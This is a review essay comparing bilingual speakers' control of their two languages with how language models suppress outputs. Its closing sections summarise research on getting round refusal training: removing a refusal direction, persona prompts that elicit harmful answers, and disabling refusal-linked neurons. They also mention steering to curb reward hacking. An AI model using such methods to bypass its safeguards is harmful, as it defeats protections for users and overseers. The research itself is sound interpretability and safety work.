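Bilinguals can also show an after-effect without switching back and forth between languages. They complete one block in their second language and then another in their dominant language. If they inhibited the dominant language throughout the first block, some of that inhibition should persist and make the second block harder. *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production* reports that just reading a list of words aloud in the second language is enough to produce this effect.

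The results depend heavily on whether the pictures repeat. Francesca Branzi and colleagues had Catalan–Spanish bilinguals name pictures in one language and then in the other. When the second block used new pictures, people did worse in their first language after using their second, but using their first language did not make them worse in their second. When the pictures were the same, the first language showed no change and the second language improved. Seeing a picture again makes it easier to name, and this benefit may have cancelled out the harm to the first language. Fatigue and practice also complicate the comparison between blocks, because the second block always comes later.

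A persisting boost to the second language would also explain the after-effect, including why it mostly hurts the first language, since a weaker language would need the larger boost. Brain recordings have done little to settle which explanation is right. *Bilingual language control during single-language production* contrasts two studies. One found changes in a brain response associated with inhibition, while Branzi's group found changes in an earlier response not usually associated with it. Declerck notes that the brain response in the first study may reflect conflict between possible responses, which would occur whether or not people resolved the conflict by inhibiting one of them.

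### Selection without inhibition

Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza intend their rule, that speakers select the most active item, to cover grammar and sounds as well as words, in people who speak one language or several, so their proposal goes further than adding a boost to Green's model. An item's activation is the sum of contributions from its usual frequency, how recently the speaker used it, how well it fits the intended meaning, and the situation, including the language the listener understands. The intention to speak English adds activation to "dog" in much the same way as the idea of the animal does. If the listener knows both languages, the words in each get the same boost, and the speaker uses whichever word comes more readily.

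Part of the case against inhibition is that it raises difficult questions. If saying "chair" requires a speaker to suppress "stool" and "armchair", then inhibition is not specific to bilinguals. If it doesn't, a theorist has to explain how bilinguals acquire a mechanism that other speakers lack. It is also unclear whether a speaker who suppresses a whole language suppresses its grammar and sounds as well as its words. Bilinguals sometimes say things like "los truckos", which puts an English stem inside Spanish grammar, and they may pronounce it with sounds from both languages. Such mixtures are easier to explain if speakers select words, grammar and sounds separately.

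Their theory still includes control. Speakers set the language at the start and monitor their words just before saying them, so they can hold back a word in the wrong language as they might hold back a swear word. A word can therefore go unsaid because the speaker rejected it at the last moment, even though nothing lowered its activation earlier.

The theory explains some of the evidence well. Recent use of one language raises its activation while the other's fades, which would produce an after-effect between blocks. To explain the uneven switch cost, Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza suggest that in a mixed task both words become ready for speech and the speaker has to decide between them. The decision takes time and most delays the words that are normally ready soonest. Goldrick and Gollan accept that this could shrink the dominant language's lead, but they do not see why the decision would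 delay a word that is ready first so long that the other language overtakes it. The theory also has trouble explaining the n-2 cost, because recent use of a language should make it easier to return to, yet speakers return to it more slowly. A defender of the theory could point to interference from memories of earlier trials, but would have to show that it accounts for the whole cost in language tasks.

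### How much of Green's model can carry over

Green and his critics agree that a bilingual's unused language can become active and that the speaker's goal changes the balance between the languages. Both claims could be applied to a language model with little risk, but neither requires inhibition, since both would also be true of a system that simply chose the best-supported output.

The claim that bilingual speakers suppress a representation that stays intact is a reasonable hypothesis. Its main support is the n-2 cost, and the dominant language's lost advantage is less decisive evidence. The hypothesis may need to be more complicated than Green's version. To explain reading aloud, Goldrick and Gollan suggest that speakers can boost a language through its grammar while inhibiting its words. If so, anyone looking for inhibition in another system would have to specify which representation is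 inhibited, because an average over everything connected with a language could hide two opposite changes.

Green's proposal that people use the same inhibition for language as for other actions is less certain. Researchers often test this with the Simon task, in which people respond to a feature of a stimulus, such as its colour, and ignore its position on the screen. Declerck and Philipp cite two studies linking Simon performance to the uneven switch cost. But in *The Effects of Cognitive Control on the Subcomponents of Language Control*, people's Simon scores predicted neither their reversed dominance nor their switch costs when speaking. A demand on general attention might therefore have little effect on language control, even if that control is inhibitory.

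The rule that stronger competitors receive more inhibition is plausible, and the Turkish–German results support it, but the meta-analysis could not confirm its best-known consequence, the uneven switch cost. That asymmetry would be a poor test of whether a language model resembles a bilingual speaker, since a group of actual bilinguals could easily fail it. A better test would measure an output before the model is given a reason to suppress it, while it is suppressing it, and after the reason is removed, alongside an unrelated output that should stay the same throughout.

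## When the wrong language gets through

Naming times can show that a language has become hard to use, but speakers usually still say the right word, so researchers need to look at errors to find out whether people ever use a suppressed language by accident. Gollan and Goldrick (2016), in *Grammatical constraints on language switching*, put accidental switches at just under 1% of words, both in spontaneous speech and when bilinguals read mixed-language paragraphs aloud. Reading aloud is useful because the experimenter knows exactly which word the person was supposed to say.

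In the reading experiments, the weaker language usually intrudes on the dominant one. We might expect the opposite if speakers inhibit their dominant language, because it would then break through whenever control slipped.

### Reading two languages aloud

One paragraph in *A Switch is Not a Switch* (Gollan and Goldrick, 2018) begins "Throughout the Land of the Pig River, el name Mrs. Peace". A reader who says "the name" has translated "el" and avoided the switch into Spanish. Most participants in this line of research were San Diego students who learned Spanish first but became dominant in English through school. A picture-naming test confirmed that English was their stronger language.

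Bilinguals rarely slip into the wrong language when reading unless the text mixes languages. In *Multiple levels of bilingual language control* (2014), Tamar Gollan and colleagues had 32 Spanish–English bilinguals read some paragraphs in one language and others that mixed the two haphazardly. Nearly all the intrusions came from the mixed paragraphs. The 2018 experiment had the same result. Of its 86 readers, 81 made no intrusions in single-language paragraphs, and the other five made one each. In mixed paragraphs, 78 readers made at least one, and the average was four.

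A bilingual reading a page of Spanish is therefore unlikely to lapse into English. But this is a fairly easy test of control, because the printed words support the right language at every step, and someone speaking freely has no such support.

In the 2014 experiment, most intrusions were on *function words*, such as "the", "he" and "but", which do grammatical work. Fewer were on *content words*, such as "dog", which carry more of the meaning. This difference is common but not universal. When Gollan and Goldrick tested 97 young bilinguals in 2016, the readers made intrusions where the language changed on 1.5% of function words and 1.3% of content words, but the difference was not significant. Function words are also short, and people make more intrusions on short words. In the 2018 data, the overall difference disappeared after Gollan and Goldrick controlled for length.

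These errors don't seem to come from misreading, which would reveal little about speech. People make them even when the two words look nothing alike. Goldrick and Gollan give the example of Mandarin–English bilinguals, who confuse "or" with "或". Eye tracking in the 2014 experiment showed that when readers said the wrong word, they were usually looking at the right one or at another word in the same language as the right one.

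### Which language intrudes

In much of the earlier research, English switch words appeared only in paragraphs written mainly in Spanish. English-dominant readers might have made more errors on those words simply because the paragraphs were harder for them. To rule this out, Goldrick and Gollan ran a new experiment with mainly English and mainly Spanish versions of the same paragraphs, each a little over 100 words long with about 27 language switches. Forty-eight English-dominant bilinguals each read 16 paragraphs aloud over Zoom, eight mainly English and eight mainly Spanish.

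The readers produced 607 intrusions, between 2 and 37 each. These occurred on 1.97% of the words where the language changed and on 0.32% of other words. At the switches, readers made more errors when the intended word was English, whether they were briefly leaving Spanish or returning to English in a mainly English paragraph. About 83% of participants showed this pattern. Yet participants read the mainly English paragraphs faster, averaging 41.7 seconds compared with 44.5 for the mainly Spanish ones, so English was still their easier language to read.

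The results for words that involved no switch were less consistent. In mainly Spanish paragraphs, English words again had the higher error rate. In mainly English paragraphs, the error rates for the two languages did not differ significantly. More readers made an error on at least one English word (56%) than on at least one Spanish word (23%), but those paragraphs contained many more English words. Goldrick and Gollan count even the lack of a significant difference as a sign of inhibition, because the dominant language should normally have had an advantage, though it is weaker evidence than the reversal at the switches.

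The readers in the 2016 experiment also made 2,271 errors within a single language, such as saying "such" for "much". These errors were more common in Spanish, as one would expect from people who know English better, and were no more common at switches than elsewhere. Intrusions, by contrast, affected English words more often and were more common at switches. So whatever makes English words vulnerable to intrusions doesn't make English harder in general.

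If an English-dominant reader inhibits English while reading Spanish aloud, a failure of that inhibition should make English words replace Spanish ones. More often, the reader reaches a printed English word and says it in Spanish. The inhibition, if there is any, seems to have lasted too long and left English hard to access when the reader needs it, which this report doesn't count as release. Gollan and Goldrick write that this allows the weaker language to "muscle in".

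A simple competition account has trouble explaining the direction of these errors, because it predicts that English, the stronger language, should intrude more than Spanish when control is loose. Adding a boost to the weaker language can explain the direction, since it would make Spanish words more likely to beat English ones. Errors are therefore no better than naming times for distinguishing inhibition from a boost.

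The dominant language can intrude in other situations. Quinn and colleagues describe a study of spontaneous speech by 45 Dutch learners of English, who also slipped mostly on function words. These speakers were trying to use only English, so their unintended words came from Dutch, their first language. We can't tell from such slips alone whether they are release or non-engagement, where the speaker never began to suppress Dutch at that point in the sentence.

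### Whether readers overlook English words

The errors on English words might instead come from readers skipping familiar words or barely looking at them. Quinn and colleagues tested this idea by tracking the eyes of 48 English-dominant bilinguals as they read four stories aloud. Each story appeared in four versions: all English, all Spanish, mainly English and mainly Spanish. The mixed versions had ten switch words. Readers made intrusions on the following shares of them:

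| Language of the printed word | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 6% |
| Spanish | 7% | 1% |

The rates are much higher than in other experiments because Quinn and colleagues chose words and stories that had already produced many intrusions. As usual, English function words produced the most intrusions.

Readers skipped English and Spanish function words about equally often, but looked back at the English ones more. When they said an English function word correctly, they had looked back at it about 40% of the time, roughly twice as often as for English content words or Spanish function words. In 88% of these cases they looked back before they began to say the word, on average 430 milliseconds before. Quinn and colleagues conclude that readers check these words more carefully than others and still get many of them wrong. This makes inattention a much less likely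 explanation, although it doesn't directly show that readers inhibit English.

*Competition for selection drives the nature of bilingual language control* (2025) concludes that reading aloud doesn't trigger inhibition of the dominant language as a whole. In its experiment, 48 English-dominant bilinguals switched between English and Spanish while naming single pictures and while reading single words aloud. Switching into English slowed them more than switching into Spanish in both tasks, but only picture naming produced reversed dominance, meaning slower responses overall in the dominant language.

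If so, intrusions in paragraphs might come from something else, perhaps the grammar of connected text. Quinn and colleagues offer another possibility, that printed words in the weaker language already get support from the page, so readers need less inhibition than speakers do. On that view, dominance would affect ordinary speech more strongly. It seems risky to treat paragraph errors and picture-naming times as measures of one process, even though the dominant language does worse on both.

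### How the surrounding words help or hinder

Intrusions are more likely on some switches than on others. The mixed paragraphs in the 2018 experiment each had a *default language*, which either made up most of the paragraph or set its basic structure. Readers switched out of it six times and back into it six times. Depending on the condition, they made intrusions on 1.2% to 8.6% of the switches out, but on no more than 1.4% of the switches back. This held whether the default was English or Spanish.

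Speakers can apparently return easily to a language that is already supplying the sentence's grammar, even if they might also be inhibiting it. Gollan and Goldrick infer that choosing a default language and inhibiting the dominant one are separate kinds of control.

The 2018 experiment also varied the length of each switch into the other language. Some participants read "el name Mrs. Peace was well known", with one Spanish word in an English sentence. Others read "el nombre doña Paz era bien conocido", which continues in Spanish for several words. The longer switches made intrusions on function words less common but had no detectable effect on intrusions on content words. Gollan and Goldrick suggest that because readers' eyes run ahead of their voices, they see the coming Spanish and temporarily change to Spanish grammar, which helps them retrieve "el".

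In their 2016 experiment, Gollan and Goldrick compared switches that bilinguals might naturally make with haphazard ones. For example, switching to Spanish for the noun is more natural in "the man" than in "the old man", because Spanish usually puts the adjective after the noun. Paragraphs had 13 or 26 switches, and haphazard switches led to more intrusions only in the paragraphs with 26. Doubling the number of natural switches slowed reading but did not increase intrusions, and if anything reduced them.

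These results make it possible to describe many intrusions without assuming that inhibition was released. A reader in the middle of a Spanish sentence may fail to start the task of speaking English when a lone English word appears, and carry on in Spanish. Such non-engagement explains why switches out of the default language are harder than switches back, but not why intrusions affect English words more than Spanish ones in equivalent positions.

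Readers make fewer intrusions when switching back to the default language than when switching out of it, but frequent switching weakens this advantage. In Goldrick and Gollan's experiment, where each paragraph had 27 switches, readers made about as many intrusions in both directions. They still made somewhat fewer errors when switching back if accent errors and half-finished intrusions are also counted.

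### How a wrong word gets past the speaker

People can also catch a wrong word before they finish saying it. A listener hears an intrusion only when the speaker prepares the wrong word and then doesn't stop it. Intrusions could therefore increase because speakers prepare the wrong word more often or because they stop it less often.

*Bilingual language interference initiates error detection* compares the theory that people detect such errors through comprehension, much as they would understand someone else's speech, with the theory that conflict between words itself alerts them. The conflict theory predicts better detection when people have just changed language, because the languages interfere most then. Quinn and colleagues report that bilinguals repaired more of their intrusions on switch trials, so the conditions that cause the most errors may also help people notice them.

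When a function word comes out in the wrong language, speakers rarely stop partway through it. Quinn and colleagues suggest that these words are so short and practised that people finish saying them before they can correct them. Longer content words leave time to stop. This may explain why so many of the intrusions that listeners hear are function words, even if speakers also prepare content words in the wrong language fairly often.

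If illness, age or a second task increases intrusions, the direction of the errors and the number of corrections can help identify the cause. For a reader who is dominant in English, three kinds of failure should have different effects:

| What gets worse | English replaces Spanish | Spanish replaces English | Self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting English | More often | Less often | Little change |
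| Lifting the inhibition of English | Little change | More often | Little change |
| Noticing a wrong word in time | More often | More often | Fewer |

Only the first row describes release. The predictions are rough because one person can have several of these problems at once, but they are more informative than a total.

### Ageing and brain disease

Gollan and Goldrick compared 20 older bilinguals with 20 younger ones who were equally good at naming pictures in each language. The older group made 345 intrusions and the younger group 176. Older readers also corrected a smaller share of their intrusions partway through than younger readers did, 31% versus 41% on content words and 1.4% versus 5.4% on function words.

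Both age groups made more intrusions on English words than on Spanish ones, and the difference did not vary detectably with age. If older people had lost some of their ability to inhibit English, the difference should have been smaller in the older group. Gollan and Goldrick therefore attribute the older group's extra errors mainly to poorer monitoring. The older group also made more slips within a single language, which fits a broader problem than keeping languages apart. But this comparison of the two languages included only 17 people from each age group, so it could have missed a moderate change in inhibition.

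Goldrick and Gollan cite a study in which older bilinguals who named items one at a time did not show reversed dominance. Weaker inhibition would explain that result, since the dominant language would stay easier to use. So would better judgement about how much inhibition to apply, because dominance reverses only when a speaker inhibits the dominant language too much. Goldrick and Gollan call the intact reversal in older people's reading puzzling.

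The 2016 experiments also measured general control. In the Trail Making Test, people first draw a line connecting numbers in order, then alternate between numbers and letters. In both age groups, participants who slowed down more on the alternating part made more intrusions, but not more slips within a language. Scores on two of the usual tests of ignoring distraction, the Stroop task and a similar task with misleading arrows, did not predict intrusions. Being able to shift between tasks seems to help people avoid the wrong language, but this is a correlation, and it doesn't show that tiring or distracting someone would cause more intrusions.

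Alzheimer's disease produced a clearer difference. *Bilingual language intrusions and other speech errors in Alzheimer's disease* reports on 12 Spanish–English bilinguals with the disease and 19 matched controls, who read eight paragraphs aloud. The mixed-language paragraphs each contained six words from the other language. The patients made more intrusions than the controls and corrected themselves less often, especially when reading in their weaker language and having to switch into their dominant one.

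Release predicts the opposite. If the disease had only weakened inhibition of the dominant language, its words should have become easier to say in those paragraphs. The pattern fits a combination of poorer monitoring and trouble lifting inhibition. The paper describes an impaired ability to monitor which language a word belongs to while regulating inhibition. The patients also made more errors within a single language, and the increase was not consistently greater in either language. Twelve patients are too few to settle how the disease affects each part of language control, but the study does not support the idea that damaged control releases the dominant language.

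In rare cases, patients can translate into a language they cannot otherwise speak. That language can't have been lost, but this doesn't show that inhibition was blocking it. The word they are translating gives them a specific meaning and a related word form, and that extra support might help them produce words in a weakened language even if nothing was suppressing it.

### A second task, fatigue and repetition

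On Green's resource account, a second task could release a suppressed language only if it drew on the same resource as language control and if losing some of that resource weakened the suppression. De Bruin and McGarrigle (2024) report evidence for a shared resource in *Dual-tasking while using two languages*. They asked 40 Mandarin–English bilinguals to name pictures while judging whether tones were high or low. In one condition a cue set the language, and in the other the participants could use whichever they liked.

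When a cue determined the language, participants responded to the tones more slowly, named the pictures more slowly and rated the work as harder. If people have a fixed amount of attention, the slower responses to the tones suggest that naming was using more of it. However, changing languages added a similar delay whether or not a cue determined the language.

De Bruin and McGarrigle attribute the difference in effort to monitoring the cues and choosing the language to match. A heavy load might therefore make someone miss a cue without weakening any inhibition already in place, which would be an error of non-engagement. Their experiment doesn't test whether load releases a language, because participants heard tones in both conditions and the main results concern speed and effort. A direct test would count intrusions from each language into the other, with and without the second task.

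One part of the 2018 reading experiment was a small step towards such a test. Halfway through, Gollan and Goldrick told half the participants that they would have to summarise the paragraphs after reading them. Having to remember the content while reading aloud adds a fairly mild demand. The instruction did not interact with the language of the words or with any of the other factors they varied, so there was no sign that it freed the dominant language in particular.

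Rushing doesn't seem to explain the errors in that experiment either. Where reading speed was related to intrusions, people read the paragraphs that caused more intrusions more slowly, probably because those paragraphs were harder. But the participants chose their own pace, so we can't tell what would happen if they were forced to hurry.

Fatigue is a plausible cause of intrusions. *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* states that mental fatigue and stress weaken control and increase interference between languages, but it takes this claim from earlier work. Goldrick and Gollan report that Albert Costa, the psychologist who argued that highly proficient bilinguals could manage without inhibition, found it exhausting to speak English for long periods. Late in the evening he sometimes insisted on switching to another language, even when Goldrick, who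 spoke only English, couldn't follow. The story illustrates the effort of using a weaker language, but Costa switched on purpose, so it isn't an example of an intrusion.

Longer use can also leave the dominant language at a greater disadvantage. In the 2025 comparison of picture naming and reading, only the weaker language benefited from repetition. Continued inhibition may have cancelled the benefit for the dominant language, or its words may have had less room to improve because people already retrieve them easily. This result and the earlier finding that reversed dominance grew over a long session give little reason to expect control to wear out just because a task goes on.

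### The conditions ranked by evidence

The following order reflects how well the evidence links each condition to more intrusions, from strongest to weakest.

1. Mixing languages, especially at the point of a switch. Several experiments agree on this, and most of the errors replace dominant-language words, so they don't look like release.
2. Little support from the surrounding grammar. Isolated function words and frequent unnatural switches both increase errors, probably because the reader carries on in the language already in use.
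3. Older age. The matched comparison was small, but the drop in self-corrections points to monitoring.
4. Alzheimer's disease. Intrusions increased most on switches into the dominant language, which is the wrong direction for release, though only 12 patients took part.
5. Fatigue and stress. The claim is reasonable, but the evidence here is indirect and doesn't identify which language would intrude.
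6. A second task. It competes with cued naming for attention, but de Bruin and McGarrigle's results leave open whether it causes intrusions, let alone whether it releases the dominant language.

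## How language models hold outputs back

Psychologists infer inhibition from slow responses and wrong words because they can't directly measure how active "perro" is in someone's mind. Researchers who study a language model can record every activation, change any of them and run the same text again. This lets them look for the process itself as well as its effects, though it doesn't settle the debate over inhibition and competition.

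People have four main ways to hold back a model's outputs:

| Method | What people supply | What it changes | What should remain of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence in the prompt, such as "Do not mention knives" | Activations, by way of attention to that sentence | All of it |
| Trained refusal | Example refusals, or ratings that favour them | Weights, which then lead to a refusal when a request looks harmful | Most or all of it |
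| Steering or capping | A direction, with a strength or a limit | Activations, by direct arithmetic | All of it |
| Unlearning | Material the model should lose | Weights that support the knowledge | None, if it works |

### Telling a model not to say something

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using any of the words listed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has language models play it under three kinds of prohibition. The first puts the forbidden words in the prompt, the second blocks those tokens as the model writes, and the third alters the model's internal representations of the forbidden concepts. The simplest is blocking, in which the program that draws each token skips the forbidden ones, so a model could give "knife" a probability of 90% and still never write it. An instruction in the prompt has to work by changing the model's probabilities.

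*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests instructions that forbid a word, using 2,500 prompts that call for a single-word answer. If a prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris", the question makes "Paris" more likely while the instruction should make it less likely. The instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability when models complied, but when they failed, it lowered the probability much less or not at all, and sometimes raised it. The failures look more like suppression that never engaged than strong suppression that later weakened, although the lower probability in the successful cases could come from competition rather than suppression.

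In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish inhibition from competition in how models process the word "not". Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could use inhibition, raising the scores of all animals and then lowering those of amphibians, or competition, building a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours "mammal".

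They found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small models whose weights are public. Early layers copied information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers carried the combined meaning to the end of the sentence, and later layers raised the scores of suitable answers. To read the intermediate steps, Zhou and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's last step to activations from an earlier layer and shows which tokens they favour. In more than 80% of the examples, the middle layers favoured tokens related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, they also lowered the scores of tokens related to the thing negated, such as "Europeans" when the phrase ruled out Europe. These percentages count how often a recognisable token appeared and don't measure how much each process contributed to the answer,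 but they suggest that competition contributed more.

The same experiments show how a model could break a prohibition even if no inhibition has weakened. Given two possible answers, six models chose the right one on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, and they completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet adding "not" shifted the scores towards the right answer at least 95% of the time. Attention in later layers promoted the usual association, which outweighed the negation. When Zhou and colleagues disabled that attention in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that a negated description isn't the same as an order to avoid a topic, so this is only a possible explanation for why models break prohibitions.

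### Whether the forbidden concept stays active

Ramnauth and Scassellati used probes to look for the forbidden concept itself in the model's activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that multiplies the activations h by a learned list of numbers w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 (σ(w·h + b)). They trained one probe for each of 17 concepts, using texts that evoked the concept and similar texts that didn't.

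The probes had average AUCs between about 0.90 and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen text with the concept a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes were therefore good at recognising the concepts, but AUC doesn't measure how much of a forbidden concept survives suppression.

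The evidence about suppression comes from applying the probes to new prompts. Some asked for a description of the Arctic, some asked for the same description with a white bear in it, and others forbade the bear. In all three models, scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when the prompt forbade it, and lowest when the prompt left it out. Overall, the results didn't support Ramnauth and Scassellati's expectation that forbidding a concept might make it more active than requesting it, as when people told not to think of a white bear can't stop thinking about it.

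For the comparison across models, the prompts described the forbidden concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", so the probes weren't just detecting the word. They could still have been detecting the description, because the researchers averaged the activations over many token positions. At the last position alone, the effect of a direct ban in Llama was largest in layer 3, where the average score was 0.67 with the ban and 0.39 with no mention of the concept. The effect shrank in deeper layers, whereas a request for the concept kept the score high. Later layers may be inhibiting the concept, or it may simply be less relevant when the model is writing about something else.

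Whether the ban looks like inhibition depends on the baseline, a problem MacLeod raised. Llama mentioned the concept in 10% of responses when the prompt left it out and in none when the prompt banned it, but the ban made the concept easier to detect inside the model. Compared with a prompt that asked for the concept, the ban made it both rarer in the output and harder to detect inside the model. Only this second comparison looks like inhibition, and even there the request may have raised the concept without the ban suppressing anything.

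Recovering information from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that their evidence is correlational. They found that text written under a ban was slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from prompts that never raised it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The difference was about 0.012 on their similarity measure, and it could come from the wording of the ban.

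A model can also keep an unspoken word active because its task depends on that word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The logit lens showed a clear peak in the probability of "smile" around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to other secrets, such as the user's gender. These models clearly retained their secrets. But a secret word's probability could peak in a middle layer and then fall because the words of the hint became more probable, so the peak doesn't establish that anything suppressed the secret word.

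### Components that push words down

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest case of one part of a model lowering a particular word's score. The part is an attention *head* in GPT-2 Small, an early model that is tiny by current standards. Each layer has several heads, which carry different information between tokens. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" because the word has already occurred. In response, the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers disabled everything else the head did, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the output.

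Copy suppression is close to Green's reactive inhibition. A copy-suppressing head acts on a word that is already active, and the word stays available for later sentences. The head also stops when there is nothing to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues disabled three other heads that normally copy a name into the output, the copy-suppressing heads lowered that name's score less. The copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the model's recovery from losing those three heads. But copy suppression affects a word's score near the end of the computation, not the concept behind the word, and its usual function is to prevent needless repetition.

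Models seem to learn this kind of suppression separately from the copying it corrects. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested models throughout training with unfinished sentences that name Mary and John together, then name John again as the one handing over a drink. The missing last word should be "Mary", but early in training the models came to prefer "John". One with 160 million weights chose the correct name only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it gave that name less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained head into the early model, it recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

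Some suppressing components are single *neurons*, units in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of certain tokens, in ordinary models and in looped models, which run some of their layers several times. In most of the looped models, these neurons are mainly in the final layers, which run only once. The classification depends on a neuron's weights, so it describes what the neuron does when active but can't show whether it held back a particular word.

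Other work uses "suppression" more loosely. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models fail to count the letters in a word even though probes can read the right count from their activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers are mostly responsible for the failure. But the paper measures suppression by the gap in probability between right and wrong answers, which also changes if the wrong answers gain while the right one keeps its score. The same ambiguity arose with "knife" and "spoon", but this paper has no comparison like "bowl" to resolve it.

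### Steering and capping a direction

Researchers can also weaken a concept themselves by changing the model's activations h at some layer, using a vector v of length one that points in the concept's direction. The *projection* h·v measures how far h lies along v, and (h·v)v is the part of h in that direction. Subtracting this part from h leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The table shows the main operations for a concept whose projection starts at 7.

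| Operation | New activations | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | h − (h·v)v | 0 |
| Add a multiple α of it | h + αv | 9, if α = 2 |
| Cap it at τ | h − max(0, h·v − τ)v | 4, if τ = 4 |
| Hold it above a floor τ | h + max(0, τ − h·v)v | 10, if τ = 10 |

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines addition, caps and floors in this form and applies them to every token of a model's reasoning to discourage it from gaming the way it is scored. Addition shifts every token by the same amount, while a cap changes only tokens whose projection exceeds the limit, removing exactly the excess.

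A cap works much like Green's inhibition, in that the more active a concept is, the more the cap reduces it. In Green's account, however, inhibition has to linger, while a cap is applied afresh at each token and never pushes a concept below the limit. Once a researcher switches the cap off, it has no direct after-effect, though the text already written will still influence what follows.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method that reduces harmful answers by keeping a model near its usual persona, a helpful assistant, without identifying harmful content. The axis is a direction that separates this persona from other characters the model can play. The experiments used prompts that told models to adopt personas likely to comply with harmful requests. Across three models, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request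 without a persona. The method is called activation capping, although it sets a floor, which kept two of the models at least as far towards the assistant end of the axis as they typically were. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on four tests of ability.

Models sometimes counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a direction for something irrelevant. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying down. While the steering was still on, it then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to the physics of light.

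Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer and improved it in only 3.8% of steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested what the recovery depended on. An unsteered model also corrected itself when they gave it an off-topic opening, so noticing the error seems to depend mostly on the text already written. It was harder to explain why the model stayed on topic afterwards, because under the same steering, text improved about twice as much after a natural correction as after an on-topic opening of the same length. They also identified 26 internal features linked to self-correction, and setting these to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%.

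Something beyond the preceding words seems to help the model resist the irrelevant concept, but it could work by inhibiting that concept or by strengthening the right topic. The restart is more like a bilingual speaker correcting a wrong word than preventing one, because it depends on monitoring and happens after the unwanted output has appeared.

### Trained refusal

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of refusals or by adjusting its weights towards answers that people or other models prefer. Two findings from 2024 suggested that such training leaves much of the model's original ability in place. Andrew Lee and colleagues studied preference training that made a small model, GPT-2, less toxic, and concluded that the model had learned to bypass the components behind toxic text without losing them. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction. *Minionese*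 (2026) recounts that removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that removing a refusal direction from the activations throughout a model lowered its refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8% to 6.3%. Removing a direction can't add facts that the model never learned, so any correct details in the new answers must have come from its weights. However, the refusal rate doesn't measure how many of those answers were correct.

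In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. They compared 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. For each set, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts the model should decline. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B typically scored 0.4 to 0.6.

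Adding any of these directions had much the same effect: models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The style of refusal varied, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction mostly stopped models from refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. A researcher who only added directions could easily conclude that all refusals share one mechanism.

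Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, propose that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines why, which would explain both results. They compared requests that a model should refuse because it can't have the information needed to answer with closely matched requests that it should refuse for safety. The two kinds of refusal shared a large part of their direction from fairly early layers, and their differences became pronounced only near the final layers.

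The shared direction raises the scores of words like "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". Refusal therefore suppresses some words, but "sure" could open any helpful answer, so lowering its score doesn't inhibit the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. *Minionese* also reports 2025 work that separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Some prompts that bypass refusal leave the recognition of harm intact.

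A component that strongly affects refusals may control only their wording. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) link about 50 neurons to an "opposition circuit", in which later training opposes a tendency from the model's original training. Disabling these neurons changed the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful prompts, but only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. Someone checking only for the usual refusal phrases might have thought the safeguard was gone.

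A refusal also develops as the model writes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that adding a direction for detecting harm at one layer made refusal words more likely in the next couple of layers, but the effect vanished by the output. Adding it again for every new token restored about 65% of the refusal effect. Once a response starts as a refusal, its own words make the model more likely to keep refusing, which is another form of competition.

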